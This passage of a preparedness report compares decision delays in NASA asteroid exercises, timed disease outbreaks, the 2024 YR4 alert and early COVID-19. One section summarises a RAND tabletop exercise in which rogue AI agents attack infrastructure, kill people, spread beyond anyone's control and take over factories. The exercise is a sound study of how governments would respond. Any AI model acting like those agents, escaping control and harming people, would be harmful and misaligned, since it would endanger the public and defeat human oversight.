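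This is agency officials' guess about how legislators would behave. Congress has never had to respond to a 72% chance of a regional disaster, and public alarm might push it to act sooner.

While they waited for money, NASA's leaders would look for spacecraft they could reroute, such as Lucy, a probe built to fly past asteroids. The European Space Agency's representative suggested its Gaia space telescope. The experts were cautious because a spacecraft built for another purpose is more likely to miss the measurements that matter.

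### Who decides, and by when

SMPAG only advises, and governments decide whether to fly a mission, but some participants thought that SMPAG would choose the mission. The US and international protocols set the conditions under which governments should start considering a mission, but neither covers how to select one. After two days of discussion, NASA concluded that the process "remains unclear" both in the United States and internationally.

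A representative of US Space Command suggested that governments first agree how much risk they were willing to accept, then use that level to determine which missions to fly. NASA had always listed the feasible missions first and then calculated how much risk would remain. An agreed level would save governments from having the same argument over each new asteroid, but nobody at the exercise could say what that level should be.

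The participants also lacked go/no-go dates. Their charts showed when each mission would launch and arrive, but not the deadline for authorising it. An official from the Department of Homeland Security wanted the briefing for leaders to work backwards from the impact and show which options each delay would rule out. NASA recommended listing the go/no-go dates with the money due at each, so that leaders could approve a first instalment without committing to the whole cost.

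Disaster managers, who usually plan over much shorter periods, thought fourteen years was generous, but the space agencies thought it was tight. More participants came to share the agencies' view as the exercise went on. Fourteen years would also include four US presidential elections, so the officials who started a mission would probably not be there to finish it.

### A nuclear option left too late

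Nuclear devices divided the 2024 participants more than any other method. State Department officials regarded them as a last resort and wanted to delay discussing them as long as possible. A National Space Council staff member pointed out that the question might come up early if a rendezvous scout was going to carry a device. Another participant asked how the United States would feel if a hostile country in the danger zone sent one on its own.

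Five years earlier, a scenario presented on the fourth day of the 2019 Planetary Defense Conference showed what such a disagreement might lead to (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options*, 2019). In the scenario, it is 3 September 2024 and an impact is due at the end of April 2027. Space agencies have sent six impactors. One failed at launch, two broke down on the way and three hit the asteroid. The first hit unexpectedly broke it apart, and a fragment 50–80 metres wide is still heading for Earth. No nuclear device is at the asteroid because of "widespread controversy that was not resolved in time".

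By this stage deflection is no longer possible, because a push strong enough to make the fragment miss would break it up. The planners therefore propose to shatter it with a 300-kiloton device, so that the pieces scatter and the few that still reach Earth burn up in the atmosphere. They list five possible launches between March and September 2025, with preparation times of 152 to 336 days, whereas NASA usually takes three years to prepare a simple flyby.

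All five preparation times imply a start date of about 21 October 2024, seven weeks after the date of the scenario. Barbee and colleagues do not explain the interval. If it was meant for making the decision, governments would have seven weeks to settle a dispute they had already failed to settle once.

The slides also don't show whether people at the conference reached this deadlock themselves or the scenario's writers supplied it. If the writers did, the scenario is evidence that specialists find such a deadlock plausible, but not evidence of how often governments would end up in one.

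### An AI emergency before the National Security Council

RAND's exercises begin after an attack has already happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario, each with 11 to 14 players. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council that advises the president in a crisis. Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

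In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents (programs that act on their own) that nobody controls. The agents are now spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories.

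Characterization was the main difficulty in the first half. Smith and colleagues did not time the discussions, but in every run the players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked:

- If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for further moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

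Players considered it very difficult to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Misidentifying the attacker could therefore lead to the wrong response. In the asteroid exercises, by contrast, a scout spacecraft was worth having whatever the asteroid turned out to be.

The players dealt with this partly by looking for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. With measures like these, implementation can begin before characterization is complete, with little risk of having to reverse them later.

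For characterization, the players had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model, trace its origin or owner, or tell an accident from an intentional attack. They noted that most people with these skills work for private companies, so the government might need to arrange their help beforehand. For the decision, they wanted rules for engaging a rogue AI, estimates of the economic damage that emergency measures would cause, and a private channel to China already in place. For implementation, they wanted a way to work with companies to shut down selected systems those companies run, backups for finance, food and health care, and a way to attack the rogue agents. Players in one run added that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary communications.

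Faster attribution might not have been enough. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as it had by the second half of the exercise. If so, implementation would limit the response even if analysts had identified the attacker on the first day. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may have a rapid means of attribution, which would show whether faster attribution makes much difference.

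The week between the two halves also doesn't indicate how long attribution would take, because the scenario supplied the answer on schedule, whatever the players had done. The team made small changes to the scenario between runs, so the four runs are not exact repetitions.

### What the organisers decide in advance

All these exercises begin after someone has noticed the threat. The organisers choose the warning time, and experts give the players facts that are correct within the scenario. Earlier detection topped the list of gaps in 2022 and was missing from it in 2024, although roughly the same real asteroids remained undiscovered in both years. The main difference between the two exercises was the warning time the organisers chose.

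Lindley Johnson, who sponsored the 2022 exercise for NASA, regards undiscovered asteroids as the largest gap in planetary defence. The 2024 exercise is not evidence against his view, because it gave participants an asteroid that had already been discovered and fourteen years' warning. That much warning would be fortunate, since even most of the large asteroids in the Rubin simulation gave less than a year. With so little time, most of the 2024 arguments about scouts and funding would never arise.

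Exercises are useful for finding missing rules. If none of the senior officials taking part can say who chooses the mission, the process is unclear whether or not the asteroid is real. Exercises are much less informative about how long a decision would take. NASA describes its exercises as "low-stress, no-fault environments", and the participants had no real money to spend or voters to answer to. None of the exercises produced an estimate of how long the decision phase would last.

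The evaluations also call for some caution. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory led the planning, running and assessment of the 2024 exercise, and many of the recommendations repeat earlier reports, so they don't independently confirm those reports. To show urgent need, NASA cites the 19% of respondents who disagreed that readiness for space missions was adequate. That is about eight people if about 41 answered, which was the average for the forms.

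Organisers could test the earlier phases by withholding more information. They might mix false alarms with real threats, or give astronomers raw observations without telling them whether there was anything to find. RAND did some of this by hiding the attacker's identity for the first half of its exercise, and its players immediately had trouble with characterization.

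## Measured delays in real disease outbreaks

Disease outbreaks are common enough for health ministries to time the phases of real emergencies, whereas in a tabletop exercise the organisers decide when each phase begins. More than twenty countries have begun timing outbreaks using the 7-1-7 target. They have timed well over a thousand, but it is still not obvious which phase they should try to shorten.

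### How officials time an outbreak

Tom Frieden and colleagues at Resolve to Save Lives, a health organisation based in New York, proposed the 7-1-7 target in 2021. The usual measures of readiness scored what a country had, such as laboratories and reporting rules, but COVID-19 had shown that these scores poorly predicted how its health system would perform in an outbreak. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 past outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

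Besides the date of emergence, officials write down three others. Detection is the day anyone first recorded the event in any system, on paper or on a computer. Notification is the day the news first reached a public health authority responsible for acting on it. The early response is complete when officials have done the last of seven actions, leaving out any that don't apply:

1. Start an investigation or send out a team.
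2. Analyse who is falling ill and how badly, and make a first risk assessment.
3. Confirm the cause in a laboratory.
4. Start treatment and infection control in health facilities.
5. Start countermeasures, such as vaccination, in the affected communities.
6. Start informing and involving the public.
7. Set up a way to coordinate the response.

Four of the seven actions only have to start, so a vaccination campaign counts as complete on its first day, however long it takes to reach everyone. In the 41 events, officials typically began at least one action on the day of notification but took a median of eight days to complete all seven.

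The dates come from the people who handled the outbreak. In Thailand, regional officers search investigation reports and laboratory results, and telephone local teams when a date is missing (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*). In Liberia, district officers fill in a spreadsheet and send it to the national institute (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*). *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* covers 42 events from October 2021 to December 2022. For 13 of them, response teams presented the dates to the national task force within days of detection, while there was still time to fix problems.

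### Results from 18 countries

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) covers 148 outbreaks in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Americas. Health workers detected 62% of them within seven days and notified the authorities of 75% within one day. Officials completed the early response to only 47% within seven days. About 28% of the outbreaks met all three targets.

Officials also record the causes of delays, which the Alliance calls bottlenecks. It counted 505, of which 227 (45%) were in the early response. The three most common were too few resources for the response (in 30% of outbreaks), health workers who did not suspect the disease (28%) and slow laboratory confirmation (27%). The Alliance points out that a delay in an early action can delay later ones. For example, officials may need to identify the pathogen before they can send out the right countermeasures.

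Although these figures suggest that response is the phase to shorten, its target is also the easiest to miss, because one late action out of seven is enough. If each action had a 90% chance of being on time, independently of the others, all seven would be on time in only 48% of outbreaks (0.9<sup>7</sup>), close to the 47% that the Alliance found. Real delays aren't independent, but response can still score low when no single action is usually slow.

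### Results from five countries

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) summarises studies of 1,680 outbreaks in Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia. Thailand accounts for 1,435 of them, or 85%. The Alliance's summary lists 1,415 for Thailand, but the Thai study's abstract and tables give 1,435, and the five countries add up to 1,680 only with that figure.

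The table shows the phase results for four of the countries. The Cambodian figures come from *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* (Mom, Seng and colleagues, 2026), and the South Sudanese figures come from *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* (Lako, Thon and colleagues, 2026).

| Country | Outbreaks | Detection within 7 days | Notification within 1 day | Response within 7 days | All three |
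|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Liberia | 134 | 72% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Cambodia | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| South Sudan | 18 | 50% | 91% | 56% | 44% |

Thailand's percentages leave out outbreaks with missing dates, and only 860 of the 1,435 outbreaks had the dates needed to time the response. South Sudan's 91% can't be a share of 18 outbreaks, so it must be an error or based on fewer outbreaks. The Liberia paper gives 71% for detection, but 97 of 134 is 72%.

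Thailand also counted single cases as outbreaks, and these made up 66% of its events. Across the four countries combined, about 83% of outbreaks met the detection target and 80% met the response target. Without Thailand, the shares drop to about 68% and 66%. The two shares are nearly equal with or without Thailand, whereas they were 15 percentage points apart in the 18-country data.

The pooled figures also combine countries with opposite problems. Liberia was better at detecting outbreaks than at responding to them. Of the 319 response bottlenecks its officials recorded, 103 concerned funding and 106 concerned logistics, including broken motorbikes and fuel shortages. Cambodia was better at responding, and its main difficulties were that patients sought care late, staff at private clinics did not suspect the disease, and villagers did not report sick or dead poultry, a warning sign of bird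 flu. AFENET's *Strengthening outbreak detection and response in Tanzania* describes a pattern similar to Cambodia's. Tanzanian officials responded to 78.6% of events within seven days, but early detection remained the main gap.

### Familiar and unfamiliar diseases

In Zambia, 60% of cholera outbreaks met all three targets, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards. The study covers only 35 outbreaks, so a few different results could change these percentages considerably.

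Results from the other countries suggest that unfamiliarity mainly delays detection. Cambodian health workers detected all 12 foodborne outbreaks within a week, but none of the six mpox outbreaks that quickly. After detection, officials completed the early response on time in five of the six mpox outbreaks. In Thailand, health workers detected 71% of dangerous or emerging diseases on time, below the national average, but officials responded on time to 99% of those with a recorded response.

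Familiar diseases can be detected quickly but still get a slow response. In Liberia, health workers detected 74% of outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, mostly measles, within a week, but officials completed the response on time in only 32%. In the five countries that Bochner and colleagues studied, the median response took 31 days for vaccine-preventable diseases and 3 days for viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa. One explanation is that officials treat a haemorrhagic fever as an emergency and measles as routine. Even cholera, Zambia's best-handled disease, doesn't always get a quick response. According to *An assessment of the response to Cholera outbreak in Lusaka district, Zambia*, authorities learned of an outbreak within 24 hours in October 2023, but the first response came more than 13 days after detection.

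### Missed targets and long delays

A health ministry that only counts missed targets gives a response that is one day late the same weight as a detection that is five months late. In Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a close relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks, detection reportedly took 46 days, notification less than one and the early response nine. Detection and response each count as one missed target, although detection was 39 days late and the response two. Like any reconstructed delay, the 46 days could change if investigators traced an earlier patient.

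The 18-country analysis gives only the share of missed targets, but three of the other studies also give the length of the delays. Both are needed to check whether the two ways of counting disagree more generally.

| Measure | Bochner and colleagues' five countries | Liberia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the detection target | 46% | 28% | 38% |
| Missed the response target | 51% | 41% | 14% |
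| Median detection | 6 days | 6 days | 6 days |
| Median response | 8 days | 7 days | 1 day |
| Longest detection | 157 days | 69 days | 149 days |
| Longest response | 72 days | 129 days | 101 days |

The first column is the only one where response was worse on some measures and detection on others. Officials in those five countries missed the response target in 21 events and the detection target in 19, and the median response was also longer. But the slowest quarter of detections took at least 19 days, compared with 15 for the slowest quarter of responses, and the longest delay was in detection. Response was worse on every measure in Liberia, and detection was worse on every measure in Cambodia. Relying on missed targets can therefore lead to the wrong phase, but often it doesn't. In Thailand, the medians were less than a day for detection and two days for response, which is also consistent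 with the missed targets there.

The longest delays matter more than the median for preventing catastrophes. A dangerous virus that spreads unrecorded for five months is more likely to get out of control than one for which the response finishes on day eight instead of day seven.

Some long delays have causes other than poor surveillance. Cambodia's 149-day delay was for rabies, which is timed from when someone with a dog bite comes to a health facility. Much of that time was probably the disease's incubation period, which can last for months. Cambodia's longest response, 101 days, was for dengue, which is always present there.

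Counting bottlenecks ranks the phases differently from counting missed targets. Thai officials missed the response target slightly more often than the detection target (17% versus 15%), but they recorded 597 bottlenecks in detection and only 297 in response. A bottleneck doesn't always cause a missed target. In Liberia, 331 of the 542 bottlenecks came from phases that officials finished on time.

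### What the dates leave out

None of these studies include outbreaks that nobody ever detected, because those outbreaks have no detection date from which to calculate a delay. The true record of detection must therefore be worse than the published one, by an unknown amount.

Detected outbreaks can also be left out of the data, sometimes because they went badly. Liberia excluded four outbreaks from its analysis, mainly because laboratory confirmation was severely delayed. Cambodia had usable dates for only 58 of 134 events. Bochner and colleagues let countries choose which events to study, partly based on whether records existed, and warn that officials assessing their own performance may want to look good. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Global Data Dashboard* also relies on data from countries that chose to contribute.

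Officials don't always agree on what the dates mean. One Thai officer asked whether the detection date should be the day a patient fell ill or the day the patient came to hospital. *Implementation of early warning, alert and response*, a study of the 2023 Marburg outbreak in Tanzania, measured the time until the response started rather than until it was completed, which makes the response look faster. On the assessment form in *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, from a Ugandan border crossing, officials are asked to explain how they determined each date so that later readers can check it.

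Characterization is officially part of the early response, but in practice the time it takes can be counted in another interval. For extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, Thai officials date detection from the first diagnosis of ordinary tuberculosis and notify the authorities only after a culture has confirmed the drug resistance. The culture takes 3 to 12 weeks, and this wait is counted as a notification delay even though nobody was slow to report the result. In the Lusaka cholera outbreak, the evaluators could not establish how long confirmation took.

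Delay in the decision phase is even harder to identify. The Alliance's list of bottlenecks includes delayed approvals, but Liberian officials recorded none. They recorded inadequate financing or resources 135 times. That category covers both slow release of funds and empty budgets, so one can't tell how much of the delay came from decisions.

The three targets also differ in difficulty. The notification target allows one day for what may take only a phone call, while the response target allows a week for up to seven separate actions. Some Thai officials thought a week was far too long to detect certain diseases, and others thought the target made no sense for tuberculosis. Thai law already requires hospitals to report the most dangerous diseases within three hours. A country that meets one target in 80% of outbreaks and another in 60% is therefore not necessarily weaker in the phase with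 the lower percentage.

### Has the target made countries faster?

Global Health NOW's *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread* makes the boldest claim in its title. Its author, Amanda McClelland, is a senior vice president at Resolve to Save Lives, which created the target. She describes successes such as a December 2024 cholera outbreak in South Sudan that ended after six confirmed cases and no reported deaths. But the examples come from a collection of outbreaks that officials stopped quickly, so they can't show how often countries using the target fail, or whether these countries would have done as well without it.

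McClelland also reports that Uganda detected an Ebola case in 2025 within 10 days and started responding within one day. Detection was much faster than in 2022, when it took 46 days, but still missed the target. The response time is harder to compare with the target, because it measures the time to the start of the response and the target measures the time to its completion. Uganda had also been through several Ebola outbreaks by then, so health workers might have become more alert even without a target.

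The country studies offer at best weak evidence of improvement. In Liberia, the share of outbreaks that met all three targets was 41% in the first half of 2024, 36% in the second half and 50% in the first half of 2025. Median detection and response times fell slightly, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The mix of diseases also changed. Mpox accounted for 50 of the 60 outbreaks in the last period, and officials completed the response to mpox faster than to other diseases.

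Cambodia's response seems to have improved greatly, with the share completed on time rising from 50% in 2023 to 100% in the first seven months of 2025. But there were only eight outbreaks in the first year, and the yearly figures for detection contain errors. They add up to 29 outbreaks detected on time, while the study's total is 36. The study also reports a median detection time of five days for 2025, which would mean at least half of that year's outbreaks met the seven-day target, but it puts the share at only 35%.

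The South Sudan study compares only nine outbreaks from before the country adopted the target with nine from after. Officials had the necessary dates for 9 of the 25 earlier outbreaks and all 9 of the later ones. This shows that record-keeping improved, but it makes the comparison less reliable, because the earlier outbreaks with complete records may not be typical of the rest. A stronger test would follow early and late adopters over the same months, but late adopters would have to record the dates before they started using the target.

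There is also good reason to expect some benefit from using the target. In one Thai health region, officials used it to investigate a late-detected outbreak of diarrhoea in a camp and found that aid workers had been reporting through the wrong channels. The authorities then set up a procedure for sharing data. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Implementation Review Report* (2025) encourages countries to hold such reviews early enough to improve the response under way. In 2023, Bochner and colleagues listed whether meeting the target reduces illness and death as a question for future research.

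There is better evidence for some specific remedies than for the target itself. Bochner and colleagues cite a study from Nigeria, where the government set up a fund that could quickly pay for early outbreak investigations, so officials no longer had to find money after each outbreak began. The median time to respond fell from six days to two.

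## The 2024 YR4 asteroid alert

The 2024 YR4 alert is the only time astronomers have formally warned governments that an asteroid might hit Earth. According to the *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, 2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to meet the criteria for a notification and the first about which the United Nations alerted all its member states.

### From discovery to all-clear

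An ATLAS survey telescope in Chile photographed the asteroid early on 27 December 2024, during a pass at about twice the Moon's distance from Earth. Observatories in Arizona, Japan and Australia made follow-up observations within hours. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three centres that calculate impact risks then found a small chance of an impact on 22 December 2032. The warning time was therefore almost eight years.

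Detection time depends on the date of onset. The ATLAS team later found a faint trail of the asteroid in an image from 25 December, which would make detection time two days. *2024 YR4: Identification of Possible Precoveries in 2016 IPTF Data* (2026) presents possible images from 2016. If they do show the asteroid, and someone could have recognised it in them at the time, detection took about eight years. Old images can also end an alert quickly. In 2004 the estimated probability of an impact by the asteroid Apophis reached almost 3%, but astronomers ruled that impact out within days, when they found images taken three months before its discovery.

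Nobody found such images of 2024 YR4 in time, so astronomers had to keep observing it. By 27 January 2025 the probability of impact had reached 1.2%. Two days later IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put it at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40–90 metres. An impact would have occurred somewhere in a band from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, and could have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometres away.

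The full Moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, and by then the asteroid had faded so much that only large telescopes could see it. The impact probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) says it fell below 1% on 20 February, while IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives the date as 21 February. By 23 February it was 0.004%. IAWN gave the all-clear the next day, 59 days after discovery.

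The Very Large Telescope in Chile made the last ground-based detection on 23 March. The James Webb Space Telescope could still see the asteroid and measured its diameter as 60 metres, give or take 7. After further Webb observations in May, the asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon on 22 December 2032. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the impact would release about 6.5 megatons of energy and leave a crater a kilometre wide. The main concern was debris that might reach satellites and astronauts orbiting Earth.

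### Why the probability rose before it fell

Astronomers can only narrow an asteroid's position eight years ahead to a long, thin region. The impact probability is the share of that region, weighted by likelihood, that leads to a collision. For 2024 YR4, the part that would result in an impact was about 16,400 kilometres long, somewhat more than Earth's diameter because Earth's gravity pulls in asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss.

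If all positions in the region were equally likely, a probability of 1.3% would mean the region was about 1.26 million kilometres long, and 3.1% would mean about 530,000 kilometres. Each new observation shortened the region. While Earth was still inside, it took up a growing share of the region, so the probability rose. In late February the region shrank enough to exclude Earth, and the probability collapsed.

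In practice, positions near the middle of the region are more likely than those at the ends. De Wit and colleagues give figures for the Moon that are detailed enough to account for this. Before the 2026 observations, the best estimate put the asteroid 269,000 kilometres from Earth along the region, with a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres. It would hit the Moon if it arrived between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometres. The table shows how the probability of a lunar impact would change if the best estimate stayed the same and only the uncertainty shrank, assuming a normal distribution.

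| Standard deviation | Probability of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 11,500 km | 6.3% |
| 5,750 km | 4.3% |
| 2,300 km | 0.01% |

The first row is close to the published 4.3%. Halving the uncertainty raises the calculated probability by half, although the asteroid is no more likely to be heading for the Moon than before.

In its first notification, IAWN said that the probability of an Earth impact could reach "a couple tens of percent" by April, but would more likely drop below 1%. The probability was then 1.3%. If the only possible results had been 20% and zero, the chance of reaching 20% would have been 6.5%, because 6.5% of 20% is 1.3%. A rise to 3% was therefore an ordinary step on the way to an all-clear, and officials could not assume the rise would continue.

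### Which thresholds the asteroid crossed

IAWN and SMPAG had agreed on three thresholds for action, set out in a United Nations (2017) paper.

| Action | Time to impact | Probability | Size | Did 2024 YR4 cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN warns governments | No limit | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Yes, by 27 January 2025 |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Within 50 years | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Probability yes, size uncertain |
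| Governments start preparing on the ground | Within 20 years | Over 10% | Over 20 m | No, the peak was 3.1% |

The estimated size of 2024 YR4, 40–90 metres, straddled the second threshold. When astronomers know only an asteroid's brightness, SMPAG instead uses an absolute magnitude of about 26. 2024 YR4 was brighter than that, at about 24, so it qualified under this rule.

Crossing the threshold led SMPAG to meet on 31 January, and the group met again on 5–6 February. *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (SMPAG, 2025) records the conclusion that it was "too early to take immediate action". The group began to discuss what it might do but considered it premature to recommend specific missions, and planned to look again around the end of April.

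### Launches that would not wait for telescopes

The asteroid orbits the Sun about every four years, so ground telescopes could not see it again until June 2028. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) looked for missions that governments could fly if the asteroid turned out to be heading for the Moon. The best launch dates for a reconnaissance spacecraft were in late 2028, only months after the asteroid would reappear. Engineers would therefore have to start building the spacecraft years before anyone knew whether it was needed.

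Barbee and colleagues write that an interplanetary spacecraft typically takes three to five years from approval to launch. The latest decision dates below are their launch dates minus three and five years. The disruption missions would break the asteroid into small pieces, and the table gives the earliest and latest examples that the team worked out.

| Mission | Launch | Latest decision, 3-year build | Latest decision, 5-year build |
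|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection with an impactor | July 2028 | July 2025 | July 2023 |
| Deflection with a nuclear device | December 2028 | December 2025 | December 2023 |
| Flyby scout | December 2028 | December 2025 | December 2023 |
| Rendezvous scout | November 2029 | November 2026 | November 2024 |
| Nuclear disruption, earliest | December 2029 | December 2026 | December 2024 |
| Disruption with an impactor, earliest | April 2030 | April 2027 | April 2025 |
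| Nuclear disruption, latest | October 2031 | October 2028 | October 2026 |
| Disruption with an impactor, latest | April 2032 | April 2029 | April 2027 |

If a mission took five years to build, the first five decision dates had passed before anyone discovered the asteroid, and governments that waited for ground-based observations in June 2028 would have been too late for all eight missions. If it took three years, they could still have launched the two latest disruption missions, but would have had only four months to approve the nuclear one and ten months to approve the other.

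Another reason deflection was impractical is that too strong a push breaks the asteroid up and may leave large pieces on course. Barbee and colleagues therefore limit the push to a tenth of the asteroid's escape speed, or about 0.34 centimetres a second for an asteroid of medium mass. In November 2028, a push of 0.22 centimetres a second would have been enough to miss the Moon, wherever on it the asteroid was going to hit, but fifty days before impact the push needed would have been up to 310 centimetres a second.

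The asteroid's mass could have been anywhere from about 51,000 to 711,000 tonnes. A 72-kilogram impactor would suit most cases at the heavy end of that range, while at the light end the limit allows only about 2 kilograms at a time. Engineers would need data from a scout spacecraft to choose the impactor's mass, but the impactor had to launch by July 2028, before any scout could send back data. A launch after October 2028 would require dozens of impactors. A nuclear device on a spacecraft flying alongside the asteroid could deflect it, but such a spacecraft usually takes at least five years to build, and in August 2025 only about three years remained.

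An Earth impact would have been even harder to prevent by deflection. The orbit was the same, so the launch windows would have been much the same, but the range of positions that led to Earth was about six times as long as the range that led to the Moon. In the worst case, the asteroid would have needed a push about six times as strong, well over the limit for an asteroid of medium mass.

Disruption needs less information, because engineers can plan for the heaviest plausible asteroid and accept that they may hit a lighter one too hard. The mission must give the asteroid at least ten times its escape speed and leave no piece larger than 10 metres. Barbee and colleagues calculate that an 8.9-tonne impactor launched in April 2030 could do this for nearly the whole range of possible masses. A one-megaton nuclear device would also work. Barbee and colleagues still strongly prefer to send a scout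 first, and they want to disrupt the asteroid at least three months before the encounter so that the debris can disperse.

They also suggest ways to overlap the phases. In one plan, engineers would start on a flyby scout and an impactor in late 2025, before anyone knew whether the Moon was in danger, and use the scout's data to adjust the impactor in its last year of construction. Another plan omits the flyby and uses a nuclear device launched in December 2030, which might allow governments to wait for Webb's observations in early 2026 before starting to build.

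A decision to use a spacecraft already in flight could have waited longer. NASA could have diverted OSIRIS-APEX, which is on its way to Apophis, as late as June 2027 and still flown it past 2024 YR4 in November 2028, seven months before the flyby scout would have arrived. The diversion would have meant giving up the planned rendezvous with Apophis, and engineers would have had to check whether a spacecraft designed for slow approaches could observe such a small target at nearly 10 kilometres a second.

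A stored scout of the kind Nuth recommends would have helped less than one might expect, because the first usable launch window was in December 2025, about eleven months after discovery. It would have arrived between January and March 2027.

### Webb's observations in February 2026

In July 2025, Rivkin, de Wit and colleagues requested five hours of observing time on the Webb telescope in *Enabling early decision making for a possible lunar impact in 2032*. They estimated an 80% chance that the new data would lower the probability of a lunar impact below 1%, and a 5% chance that it would raise it above 30%. Either result would have given governments a clearer basis for a decision. Webb could measure the asteroid's position accurately only during two short windows, on 18 and 26 February 2026, when enough well-mapped stars were near it in the sky.

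Webb detected the asteroid both times, when it was about 25 times fainter than the faintest objects the largest ground telescopes can detect. De Wit and colleagues report that this cut the uncertainty along the region of possible positions by a factor of 32, from 23,000 kilometres to 720. The new best estimate was only half a standard deviation from the old one, but it was far outside the part of the region that would lead to a lunar impact. If it had moved to the middle of that part instead, the same precision would have raised the probability of a lunar impact to about 93%.

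IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) dates the end of the lunar threat to 5 March 2026. De Wit and colleagues estimate that the asteroid will pass 22,900 ± 800 kilometres from the Moon's centre. NASA gives 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface, and the difference is about the Moon's radius. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* says only "more than 20 000 km".

Webb provided the answer more than two years before ground telescopes could have. If it had instead found that an impact was likely, governments could still have chosen among five of the eight missions in the table if the spacecraft took three years to build, or two if it took five. Waiting until June 2028 would have left two missions with a three-year build and none with a five-year build. Five hours of telescope time therefore did more to preserve the options than shortening construction by a year or two would have.

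This might not have been possible with a smaller asteroid. De Wit and colleagues simulated one about 10 metres wide on the same orbit and found that it would have become too faint for ground telescopes at the start of February 2025, while its chance of hitting Earth was still above 1%. Without Webb, that probability would have remained unresolved. Asteroids of this size hit Earth about once a decade, and new surveys will find many more of them, so demand for such observations could soon exceed the time available on Webb.

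### Decisions that nobody had to make

In a review of lessons from the case, NASA (2025) credits decades of improvement in telescopes and the organisations that coordinate them. The dates support this for detection and characterization. Observers shared their schedules, three centres checked the probability independently, and governments received a warning within two days of the 1.2% estimate. However, NASA is assessing work it helped lead, and the asteroid was bright enough to follow from the ground for three months.

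The decision phase barely began. The probability of an Earth impact stayed above 1% for less than four weeks, and the threat disappeared two months before SMPAG was due to reconsider missions. Waiting was reasonable, because better data were on the way and, with a three-year build, no mission in the table needed approval before July 2025. The choice would have been harder if SMPAG had expected a five-year build, because the earliest impactor for disruption would then have needed approval by April.

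The decision about a possible Moon impact was a closer test of how long officials would wait. In December 2025, the three-year date for a flyby scout passed while the probability of a lunar impact was still 4.3% and Webb's first observation was two months away. But the threat was to satellites, and IAWN's 1% threshold did not apply because it concerns impacts with Earth. The officials' waiting is therefore poor evidence of how long they would wait if an asteroid threatened a city.

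During the 2024 YR4 alert, nobody had to approve a deflection budget, settle the law on nuclear devices in space or build a spacecraft by a deadline. If Webb's observations had put the impact probability at 93%, governments would have had about eight months to approve a rendezvous scout that would take three years to build. Officials in NASA's 2024 exercise doubted that Congress would fund a scout at a 72% impact probability, and the alert doesn't show whether they were right.

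## COVID-19 and the 2026 Ebola outbreak in Congo

The threat from 2024 YR4 disappeared before governments had to pay for a response. During COVID-19 and the Ebola outbreak that the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared in May 2026, officials had to work through the phases while people were dying. Doctors in Wuhan recognised COVID-19 within weeks of the first known cases, but many governments then took about two months to act. The virus in the Congo outbreak probably spread for more than two months before anyone raised the alarm, and there was no approved vaccine against it.

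### COVID-19 from the first patients to the vaccine

The standard chronology comes from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up in 2020 at its member states' request. Its report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), starts in December 2019, when doctors in Wuhan noticed patients with unexplained pneumonia. On 30 December the city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals, and WHO learned of the cluster the next day.

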